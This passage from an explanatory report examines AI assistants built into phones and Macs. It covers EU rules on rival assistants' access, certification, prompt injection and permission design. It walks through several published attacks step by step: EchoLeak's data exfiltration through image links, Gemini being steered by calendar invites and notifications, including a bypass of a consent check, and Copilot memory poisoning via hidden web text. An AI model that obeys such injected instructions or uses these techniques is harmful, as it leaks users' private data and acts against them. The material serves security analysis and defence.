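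The most convincing objection concerns ambient data, the live input from the microphone, camera and screen. It isn't on the restricted list, so Google can't require an application to be certified before receiving it. An assistant that had failed certification, or never applied, could apparently still watch the screen with the user's consent and read Signal messages as they appeared. It couldn't press anything, but it could spy on the user without doing so. Kleidermacher and Liderman call this "hidden background access", but the Commission promises on its page that rivals will get access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google. How hidden the access is will therefore depend partly on how clearly Android tells people that an assistant is watching.

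They also object to a requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any application powers such as screen automation. The Commission's page contains nothing about a bypass. If Google has described it correctly, the certificate would act as a warning rather than a barrier. A careful user could then run an uncertified assistant from a small developer, but a scammer on the phone could also talk a frightened person through changing the same settings.

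Kleidermacher and Liderman's complaint about the independent certifiers is weaker. They write that an application could gain access through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But according to Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, Google approves those certifiers and can revoke what they grant. Google does seem to lack a final review of each certificate before it takes effect, which their post asks for.

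Twelve security specialists, whom Google describes as independent, signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB. They know the subject well, and they would also gain business from stricter testing. DEKRA argues that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to minimize a device's exposure, while the DMA requires Google to open some of its most powerful functions. That argument deserves an answer regardless of who makes it. The Commission says that both laws apply and that Google may take necessary safeguards, which leaves Google to work out the boundary between the two obligations.

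On 28 September 2026, Google and its parent company Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. News coverage gives little idea of their legal argument about Android. The privacy objection described in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) concerns people's search queries, and so relates to a separate order to share search data, which Google also appealed against. The case doesn't by itself suspend the Android decision, and a judgment is unlikely before the certification deadlines in early 2027.

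### Whether the risk comes from the maker or from the access

Apple and Google both argue that a platform owner has an incentive to protect users that other companies don't share. Prompt injection gives this argument little support. The damage a hostile email can do depends on what the assistant may read and send and on how well its model and safeguards resist the attack, not on which company made it. The vulnerability that Aim Security found in 2025 was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a platform owner's product.

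Who makes the assistant matters more for what happens to the data after it is collected. Daring Fireball's post gives a hypothetical example in which Meta uses information from other applications to target advertisements. An operating system can restrict what an assistant collects, but once the data reaches a company's servers, the user has to rely on the company to handle it properly. This applies to platform owners too, including Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and trains on Gemini conversations by default.

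Who makes an assistant matters most when the maker is a criminal, because a fake assistant with screen automation could empty a bank account without having to trick a model. Google currently blocks this by limiting Computer Control to preinstalled assistants, and any more open system would need another way to keep fraudsters out. That is a good argument for vetting assistants, but it doesn't show that only the platform owner's assistant should get access. Google's own practice is already less restrictive, since Kleidermacher and Liderman describe Android manufacturers working with outside AI developers whom they have vetted.

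The number of assistants a person installs also matters, even if every company is careful. Someone who installs three with deep access is exposed to the mistakes of three companies. Opening the system to rivals that are at least as secure as Gemini can therefore still increase the total risk. A person who installs only one assistant avoids most of this added risk.

Apple's treatment of the Mac makes its case harder to accept. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* pointed out that Siri AI will still launch in Europe on macOS, which has long placed relatively few restrictions on other companies' software. Other programs on the Mac can already get deep access through the accessibility permission, though Apple has been changing what it requires of other companies' agents, as the section on permissions describes. Apple could reply that the DMA doesn't cover macOS,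 so it doesn't have to give rivals Siri's own routes into applications there. That is true, and it means that which Apple devices get Siri AI in Europe matches the law's coverage more closely than it matches the danger to users.

Apple's strongest point, made in its May response, is that only the operating system can enforce limits across all applications. This point doesn't rely on incentives, and Microsoft gives the same reason for building containment into Windows. But an operating system that can limit every assistant can also limit Siri and Gemini. If the built-in assistants had to follow the same rules, rivals would have much less reason to complain, and Apple and Google could argue more convincingly that the rules exist for safety.

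### What a certificate can establish

A certifier can check who is behind an assistant, how quickly the company fixes reported flaws, what it promises to do with data, and how the assistant responds to known attacks. Some published criteria can be checked in this way. Wolters Kluwer quotes one that requires the developer to have "policies and processes to monitor and assess the resilience of its AI assistant". Others are much vaguer, such as a requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Honest certifiers could disagree about what "adequately" means, and a gatekeeper could interpret it too strictly to delay a competitor.

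Tests of the model itself are harder to interpret. If a certifier sent an assistant 1,000 hostile emails and none worked, and those emails were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, the certifier could be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. An assistant with a higher rate would block all 1,000 less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Real attacks also aren't a random sample, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works, then send that version to everyone.

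The certificate also describes the assistant only as it was on the day of the test. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider can replace it without changing anything on the phone, so the certifier would need to test again whenever the model changes significantly. Testing the application can't show what later happens to users' data on the provider's servers, though an audit can examine the company's procedures and technical evidence about the servers may help.

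A certificate is more useful for keeping out anonymous developers and holding the others accountable. Google would know which company to contact after an attack and could suspend the assistant while the company fixed the flaw. It would help if Google put Gemini through the same tests as its rivals and published the results. If Gemini failed, either the test would be too strict or Gemini would have access it shouldn't have.

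### Where Siri AI stands in the EU

In June, Apple gave no date for Siri AI on European iPhones, iPads and Watches, as Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The two sides were still contradicting each other in August, and nothing public since then points to an agreement. The position Apple announced therefore still appears to apply in December 2026. A European who owns a Mac and an iPhone can have Siri AI on the Mac but not on the iPhone, and developers in the EU can't test their iPhone applications with it.

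The Android decision does not legally bind Apple, which argued in May that applying the same measures to iOS would be unlawful and would dismantle its security model. Daring Fireball still expects the Commission to demand much the same of Apple, and doubts that the Trusted System Agent would satisfy it. The certification scheme may make compromise more possible than that suggests, since Apple could propose vetting for the most sensitive features and cite the scheme as a precedent. Apple would still have to give certified rivals far more direct access than it has offered so far.

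Daring Fireball also raises the possibility that Google could withdraw the built-in version of Gemini from European phones, but isn't sure the decision would allow that. It thinks the most likely outcome is that Google builds everything the Commission wants and no major assistant uses it, because the work would be useful only on Android in the EU. Something similar happened on the iPhone. To comply with the DMA, Apple built a way for other companies to bring their own browser engines to iOS in Europe, but as of July 2026 none had done so.

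## Whether hostile text can be kept from steering the assistant

Platform owners admit that indirect prompt injection threatens their own assistants. Microsoft warns users of its experimental Windows agents that malicious text in a document or an application's interface can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. In Apple's *Secure your app*, a June 2026 talk for developers, an engineer said that solving the problem was still "an active research area". The dispute is about how often attacks succeed and how much the defences reduce an assistant's usefulness.

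### Why a model can take orders from an email

As in the example of the stolen sign-in code, the user's request and any fetched email reach the model as one text. The assistant's software usually adds markers showing where each part begins, and the model's maker trains it to give some parts more weight than others. This training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in an email, but nothing in the model prevents it from doing so. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

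Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sending the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from other text.

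A blanket rule against following instructions in emails would also break useful tasks. If a plumber writes "please reply with a time on Thursday", the user may want the assistant to reply. An attacker's request can have the same grammar and polite tone as the plumber's. They differ in whether the user wants the result, and the email doesn't contain that information.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

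- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

An attacker can trick an agent into collecting private data and handing it over if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send messages. An assistant built into an operating system does all three in its ordinary work. A mailbox alone contains both private messages and text from anyone who writes to it, and the assistant can send data out by replying to mail.

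The third capability is easy to overlook because an assistant can send data out without permission to send messages. If it can load a picture or open a web page, it can put stolen text in the web address it requests, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's logs. A list of permissions may therefore make the assistant look safer than it is.

Willison (2025) had a hunch that security was one reason Apple delayed its more personal Siri in March 2025. He thought that reading from applications and then acting for the user was the worst possible combination for prompt injection. Scientific American pointed out the same combination in the version Apple demonstrated in June 2026.

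Apple now teaches the trifecta to developers, and widens the third part to cover any action with side effects, since an attacker may want to delete photos or spend money instead of stealing data. Apple also distinguishes action poisoning from data poisoning. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the model chooses, so the user asks for an email summary and the model opens a malicious web page. In data poisoning, the model takes the action the user wanted but uses details from the attacker, such as a different recipient for a message. Some defences that work well against action poisoning barely work against data poisoning.

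### EchoLeak

Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The flaw shows how several reasonable safeguards can fail together. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The target was an employee whose Copilot could read their mail and files. The attacker had no account at the company and only sent an email.

1. The email looked like an ordinary business request to a human reader. Microsoft had a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injected instructions, but it didn't flag this one.
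2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents that might help with the answer.
3. Following the email, Copilot put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image, and included the image in its answer. Microsoft's filter for outside links missed the format the attacker had chosen.
4. The employee's application tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
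5. The Teams service fetched the attacker's address, and the details in it reached the attacker's server.

The employee didn't click anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in Copilot's answer pointed to the email. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack used the image to send the data out.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public heard of it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as theft. Researchers carried out EchoLeak as a demonstration, and Willison lists similar demonstrations against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products going back to April 2023.

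Willison adds that companies fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data had leaked. This stops the reported attack, but the model will still follow instructions in a well-phrased email, and the next researcher looks for another way to get data out.

### Invitations and notifications sent to Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web application, its mobile application and Google Assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation or an email, or shared a document, and waited for the user to ask a routine question, such as what meetings were coming up. Working only on their own accounts, the researchers got Gemini not only to leak emails but also to delete calendar events, open a flat's motorised windows and turn on its boiler. They also got it to open Zoom and stream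 video of the user, so hostile text in one application had operated another.

The paper rates 73% of the threats it analysed as high to critical risk. Each rating combines the harm an attack could do with a likelihood score, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for things like the equipment, skill and time an attacker needs. None of the six measures how often Gemini follows the hostile instructions, so the 73% is not a success rate. An attack that needs only a laptop, no special skill and less than a day, and that works at any time of year, scores 3 on four of them. If the attacker must also know the victim's email address and the victim must ask a common question, it scores 2 on the other two. The average is 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7, which counts as very likely.

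The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers. The researchers estimated that measures like these could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

One of them, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, then tried to get past the new defences. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026) describes an attack that needed no malicious software on the phone. The attacker sent a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other application that shows notifications, and the attack started when the user asked Gemini to read out new notifications, as people do while driving.

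Yair first planted an instruction for Gemini to carry out the next time the user said something like "thanks", a trick that had worked before. Gemini now refused every time. By trial and error, he concluded that Google was probably checking whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. So he got Gemini to ask permission in words the user would not understand or would not hear, and then to ask a harmless question aloud. The user answered yes to the harmless question, and the check accepted that as consent to the earlier request.

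This brought back most of the earlier attacks and added some new ones. Yair put a false fact into Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. He also got past Google's check on unsafe web addresses by using a respectable domain that redirected to Zoom. EchoLeak had similarly relied on an address that the defence trusted. For this part of the demonstration, Yair configured the test phone so that his company's domain pointed to a server he controlled. A real attacker would need their own domain with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to get.

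Another attack used no tools. Gemini announced a message from the user's manager that the manager had never sent. Yair could also have Gemini use a name from the other notifications, so the attacker didn't need to know the user's contacts. Taking away an assistant's ability to act would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the user believing what the assistant reads out.

SafeBreach reported the attacks in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) reported the patch, and there are no known cases of the attacks being used against real victims.

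### Attacks that forge the user's own request

Most of the attacks on Copilot that the security company Varonis published in 2026 began with a link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the third of these, against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer version. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot opened with the attacker's prompt already filled in and ran it at once. In tests, the prompt had Copilot find an email containing a password in a connected Gmail account. Copilot could then send what it found to an outside server as part of a web address. Varonis had repeatedly asked Copilot why such an attack couldn't work, and in doing so discovered the setting that made it possible.

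The two earlier attacks, Reprompt and SearchLeak, also needed a single click. SearchLeak combined an injected prompt with two conventional web bugs to steal sign-in codes, emails and company files from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (Taler, 2026). The Next Web noted that the attack worked despite the enterprise version's extra safeguards.

In these attacks, the hostile text arrives in the place reserved for the user's request, rather than in an email that the model is supposed to treat as untrusted. Even a model that perfectly separated requests from data would therefore follow it.

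Siri AI had a related flaw that involved no hostile text. Ben (2026) reports in *Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?* that the developer Guilherme Rambo found a faulty permission check in the test version of macOS 27, which let an application on the Mac fake a request to Siri and the user's confirmation of it. In demonstrations, Rambo used the flaw to obtain private photos and the user's location, and to unlock a door connected to Apple Home. He told Apple on 31 July 2026, and Apple fixed the check before the final release. His published work doesn't show whether the flaw affected iPhones.

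Forged requests are dangerous, but they exploit ordinary programming errors that have definite fixes. Microsoft can stop a link from running a prompt, and Apple can check which program is calling Siri. CoSnitch also included a flaw that is harder to fix. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could write an instruction into Copilot's permanent memory. The instruction would then affect every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, even if the user changed the account's password.

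| Attack | Product | How the attacker got in | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Invitations | Gemini | Calendar invitation, email or shared document | February 2025 | By late June 2025 |
| Notifications | Gemini on Android | Message in any application that sends notifications | August 2025 | By November 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
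| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link or web page | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Forged requests | Siri AI in the macOS 27 beta | Application on the same Mac | July 2026 | Before release |

Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used its findings, just as Microsoft saw none with EchoLeak. This suggests that researchers are finding these flaws first, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware. According to Varonis, a poisoned memory leaves no file or log entry that security software would flag, and a request carrying stolen data looks like any other page request from Copilot. CoSnitch also stayed open for about eight months after Microsoft learned of it.

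### How often attacks succeed

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports how often an attack worked against the language model that Apple puts on its devices and lets other developers' applications use. The researchers combined two techniques to get past Apple's filters and the model's own training, and forced the output they wanted in 76 of 100 trials with random prompts. AppleInsider reported that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and that nobody had seen the attack in use. The test came before Siri AI, and it measured whether an attacker could control the model's output, which is only the first step towards stealing anything.

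Anthropic released a safety document, called a system card, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It reports tests in which an attacker adapted its text to the model. When the model operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the test scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so these aren't the rates for a current assistant, but they show how much results depend on the setting and the number of attempts.

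Small risks add up over repeated exposures to hostile text. If each exposure has an independent probability *p* of steering the assistant, the chance that at least one of *n* exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per exposure, the chance over 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
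| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An exposure here means one hostile text that the model reads. Most emails aren't hostile. If one item in 1,000 contains an attack and the assistant reads 50 items a day, it would take about five and a half years to reach 100 exposures. An attacker targeting a specific person could expose that person's assistant to 100 hostile texts in an afternoon.

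The assumption of independence is also wrong. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. In Anthropic's results, the attacker succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been very hard to break, while others were broken quickly.

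The formula can therefore overstate the danger to a single user. If an assistant ignores an email once, it will probably ignore a second copy. But the same dependence helps an attacker who targets many people. Once an email has worked on a test phone, it will probably work on other phones with the same assistant, so the average success rate of the earlier drafts hardly matters.

### Training and filters

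The most widely used defences try to make the model, or a second program, recognise hostile text. A company can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material, or use a classifier to block suspicious text before it reaches the model. Another method, spotlighting, puts special marks around untrusted text to signal that the model should treat it with caution. Apple recommends spotlighting to developers but warns that an attacker can write text that cancels its effect.

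The large practical advantage of these methods is that they don't reduce what the assistant can do, and a company can improve them without redesigning the product. They may be why casual attacks now tend to fail. Yair's old trick used to work but began failing every time, so he had to invent a new one.

Hostile text is hard to block because an attacker can keep trying. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had mainly tested fixed attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, adjusted them as they went, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Those defences and models are now old, and better ones may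 hold up longer, but a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is now weak evidence that a defence works.

Willison objects to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

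A stricter filter also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 95% of hostile messages but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 messages, it catches 95 of the 100 hostile ones and blocks 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless, and some of those will be from people like the plumber. EchoLeak's email got past the filter because it read like a routine office request, and a filter that blocked all such requests would make Copilot useless for office mail.

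### Making the plan before reading the mail

A second approach is to design the software around the model to limit the harm if hostile text fools it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL uses one model to plan the task and another to read untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where every piece of data came from.

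Suppose a user says, "Send the watch party group the kick-off time and the name of the dessert we had last time." A CaMeL-style assistant would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The planning model sees this sentence and a list of available functions. It sees no web pages or messages. It writes a short program that looks up the match, searches the user's messages for the dessert, and sends both facts to the group.
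2. The software runs the program. It fetches a web page about the match and labels the contents as coming from that website.
3. The reading model, which can't call any functions, receives the page and has to return a time. Suppose the page also contains an instruction to find the user's latest sign-in code and send it to a stranger. The reading model has no means of doing so. At worst, it returns the wrong time.
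4. The software searches the messages and labels what it finds with the people who took part in that conversation. The reading model picks out the dessert.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a policy. The recipient came from the user's own request, so that part passes. The dessert came from a private conversation, and some members of the group weren't in it. The policy might refuse, or ask the user first.

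The sign-in code is safe because no step in the program looks for it, and the web page can't add a step. This holds even if the reading model treats everything on the page as true. Of the defenses, this is the closest to the database programmers' solution, because the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives.

CaMeL's defence causes some tasks to fail. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, according to the revised paper (the first version reported 67%). A similar system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the model, which makes it slower and more expensive. Somebody also has to write the policies.

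The loss of seven percentage points is spread unevenly across tasks. CaMeL does well when the user's request contains enough information for a plan, but badly when the plan depends on what a message says, as in "do whatever my landlord's email asks". Users will want to give an assistant jobs like that, where the untrusted text is supposed to choose the action.

Operating applications through their screens is harder still, because an agent normally looks at each screen before deciding what to press. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the planner write out all the branches in advance, such as what to do if a sign-in page appears. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. It was also vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which a misleading screen pushes the agent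 down a branch that the plan allows but the situation doesn't call for. So the strongest defence suits declared actions much better than the way Gemini operates applications on Android.

CaMeL also protects much less against data poisoning. The web page can't redirect the message to a stranger, but it can supply a false kick-off time. If the reading model is supposed to return free text, an attacker may be able to slip in a link, which the user's friends would receive from someone they trust. And because CaMeL assumes that the request comes from the user, it would have carried out the prompts in Varonis's links.

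### Taking away part of the trifecta

Removing one of the three capabilities is simpler. An agent that can't reach private data can't leak it, and one that reads only the user's own notes sees little text written by anyone else. In October 2025, Meta applied this idea in its Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three capabilities in one session. Separate agent accounts and containers can enforce such a limit without relying on the model.

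Each choice removes something people use the assistant for. Without private data, it can compare hotels but not find last year's booking. Without outside text, it can't help with a customer's complaint. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak apparently included an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. Without a way to send anything out, the assistant can summarise mail but not answer it.

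A more flexible version lets the assistant start a task with permission to send messages, then removes that permission as soon as it reads something from a stranger. This works for someone who dictates a text in the morning and listens to a summary of their mail at lunch, but not for someone who says "reply to the plumber", because the assistant has to read the plumber's message first. The system then usually asks the user to approve the reply, so the protection depends on how carefully people read approval prompts.

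Hostile text can also outlast the session in which the assistant reads it. If a web page can write to permanent memory, as in CoSnitch, the text stays there and can affect a later session in which the assistant is allowed to send data. Even functions that seem to have no side effects can store hostile text. Apple gives the example of a tea timer, whose label could hold instructions for a later attack. A system that removes capabilities for a session has to treat memory, notes and labels as untrusted unless it knows that the user wrote them.

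Trusting only known contacts would be less restrictive, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A friend may forward a stranger's message, or lose control of an account. In a group chat, a single careless member can let hostile text through.

### What result would settle the question

Testing can't show that a model will resist every hostile email, which also limits what a certificate can establish. If reliable protection has to come from the model's own judgement, tests could therefore show that hostile text can steer a platform owner's assistant, but could never fully prove that it can't.

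Designs like CaMeL could be shown to keep hostile text from steering the assistant, because their guarantee rests on ordinary code that people can inspect. To show this convincingly, a platform owner would need to build such a design into an assistant that people use and let outside researchers attack it for months with full knowledge of how it works. The researchers would have to fail to make it take any action outside the user's request, including through memory and forged requests. The company would also have to publish how many everyday tasks the assistant completes with the protection on and off. If the gap were a few percentage points on the kind of errands Apple demonstrated in June, the case for deep access would be much stronger. If the gap were closer to the one Foerster and colleagues found for screen control, users would have to give up much of the assistant's usefulness to be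 safe.

Apple has so far disclosed little that would help judge whether hostile text can be kept from steering Siri AI. Its engineers advise developers to start with deterministic protections, because people can audit them, and then add methods like spotlighting. They say that Siri AI uses "some" of the protections in the talk, without saying which, and they describe a system that asks the user to confirm an action when it rates the risk as high.

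## Whether permissions and approvals keep the user in control

Many defences against hostile text, including Gemini's added confirmations and CaMeL's policies, can end with a request for the user's approval. Assistants also rely on standing permissions that users grant during setup. A permission of this kind covers a whole class of data or functions, such as the photo library, and lasts until the user withdraws it. An approval covers one action, such as sending one message to one person.

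### Permissions for programs with a fixed purpose

A user who lets a backup program read the whole disk has a fair idea that it will copy the files to another drive every day. The permission describes only what the program can reach. The user infers how the program will use that access from knowing what backup programs are for.

A permission request does not tell the user what an agent will do with the access. Apple requires developers to explain in a sentence why their application requests access to the camera or the contacts. For an agent, an accurate explanation would be "to do whatever you ask", which gives the user no specific purpose to judge. The agent may use the same access to mail to find a flight time on Monday and cancel a subscription on Tuesday. The model chooses the steps only after the request arrives, and a stranger's email can then change them.

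Permissions can also combine to allow things the user was never asked about. Someone might let an agent read mail in March and use the browser in June. Each decision is reasonable alone, but with both permissions in place, an attacker could send an email whose instructions get the agent to leak the mailbox through the browser. Standing permissions limit the damage, but the user has agreed in advance to almost anything the agent does within those limits.

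### Full Disk Access and Apple's warning

The Mac is a useful example because Apple is changing macOS permissions in response to agents. Since macOS 10.15, applications have had to get the user's consent before opening files in places such as Documents, Downloads, the Desktop and iCloud Drive. Full Disk Access is a standing permission that bypasses most of these requests so that backup programs can work.

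Agents request Full Disk Access for the same reason. Apple publicly warned about this on 2 October 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*). *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces Apple's post to developers, which said that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple promised extra controls so that people could grant the access only through "very explicit user action", and said the risks would grow as agents became more capable.

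Heer thinks Apple was responding to a story about Muse, Meta's agent. The journalist Jason Aten had written in Inc. that Muse read and uploaded his messages without permission. Meta says Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector to do that. Aten said he had declined the connector but later found it switched on. Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. What Aten agreed to is still disputed, which is a bad sign for a system that depends on consent.

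Apple's post described no actual restrictions. Heer, who also uses the permission for disk utilities and design tools, worried that Apple might reserve it for backup software. He also expected Apple to exempt Siri, which in macOS 27 can use applications unless the user excludes them. He doesn't believe Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but the restrictions could affect rivals much as if it were.

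### What changed in the November beta

Apple showed its new controls on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. They affect Full Disk Access and a permission called Device Control and Data Access, which replaced the older Accessibility setting in macOS 27. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's description of the earlier switch, which let an application read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other application. Screen readers need some of these powers, but the switch gave all of them to any application it was turned on for.

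Apple has split that switch in two, which leaves three settings that matter for agents.

| Setting in the beta | Intended for | Narrower option |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Backup and security software | Chosen folders |
| System & App Protection Override | Tools that control other applications or automate tasks | Chosen applications |
| Accessibility | Assistive technology | None described; developers can apply for an entitlement |

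A user can therefore let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Users can also have an application ask each time it needs access, much as Windows allows for an agent's six folders, and a blue indicator appears in the menu bar while one application controls another under the override. Granting an agent the whole disk now takes several steps, which Tsai (2026) sets out in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*:

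1. The user opens the settings, clicks a plus button and finds the agent on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed the application already, so one click was enough.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default.
3. If the user chooses "Bypass System Protections" instead, a window lists each type of data that the agent could reach. Each has its own red OK button.
4. After the user has clicked every one, the button that turns on Full Disk Access becomes available.
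5. The user enters a password and confirms the change.

Few people will do this by accident. But the procedure ends before the agent does anything, so the user is still judging what the agent can access rather than what it does. It also doesn't apply to permissions that people granted earlier, so an agent that got access to the whole disk in September still has it.

The choice of folders also has a practical flaw, because an application can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it has received. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) had already complained that applications have no good way to tell whether they hold Full Disk Access. Apple advises users who don't know which folders to choose to contact the developer, which gives developers who want fewer support requests a reason to recommend the whole disk. Tsai, a Mac developer, would also like a read-only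 option, so that an agent could search the tax returns without being able to delete them.

The settings also overlap. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) points out that the override doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, but an agent can still get at some of the same data by controlling other applications. For example, an agent that can operate Mail can read messages without access to Mail's files.

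Mac developers and writers are divided. John Gruber of Daring Fireball thinks the changes give users more control and calls the design "very considered". Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting", and complained that Apple had added "new scary alerts". Even on a Mac with no data to protect, he can't leave an agent to build applications unattended. Both have a point. Someone with ten years of family email on a laptop needs more alerts than Steinberger does on an empty machine, but Apple shows them the same ones.

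On 5 December, Bonnett (2026) reported in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* that more and more agents were requesting Full Disk Access.

### Gemini arrives on the Mac

Three days after Apple released the test version, Google updated its Gemini application for the Mac to operate other programs. In *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, Friedman (2026) presents the feature as a way to automate repetitive work in applications and on websites. Gemini can click, type, navigate menus and fill in forms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026).

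Cross (2026), in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, describes the safeguards. The user chooses which applications Gemini may use, watches a live preview of its work in a background window, and can pause or stop it. Gemini asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. Cross also reports Google's own warnings:

- Gemini can read sign-in codes that appear in desktop or messaging applications.
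- A malicious instruction in one application could lead Gemini to act in another.
- Code editors and developer tools carry a higher risk, because Gemini could run commands or change files there.

A user who lets Gemini into Messages to look up a friend's address also lets it see the codes that protect a bank account. Apple's new option to choose applications doesn't prevent this, because the address and the codes are in the same application. Keeping Gemini out of Messages would protect the codes there, but many services send codes by email.

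Gemini also offers an "Always allow" option, which grants a standing permission that lasts beyond the current task. Someone may click it meaning only to approve work on a spreadsheet, and have forgotten it a month later when Gemini opens the same application for an unrelated task.

Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* similarly warns about hidden instructions. As part of the remedy, Google again has users review each task and confirm or decline it.

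### Whether people read the questions

The best-known evidence that people ignore permission requests comes from *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all of an application's permissions before installation, and the user could either accept them all or not install the application. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android later moved many of these requests to the moment when an application needs the data, so the figures don't describe current phones.

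People heed some security warnings much more often than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and about a tenth of Firefox's. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. Frequent false alarms probably explain part of the gap, though the warnings also differ in other ways.

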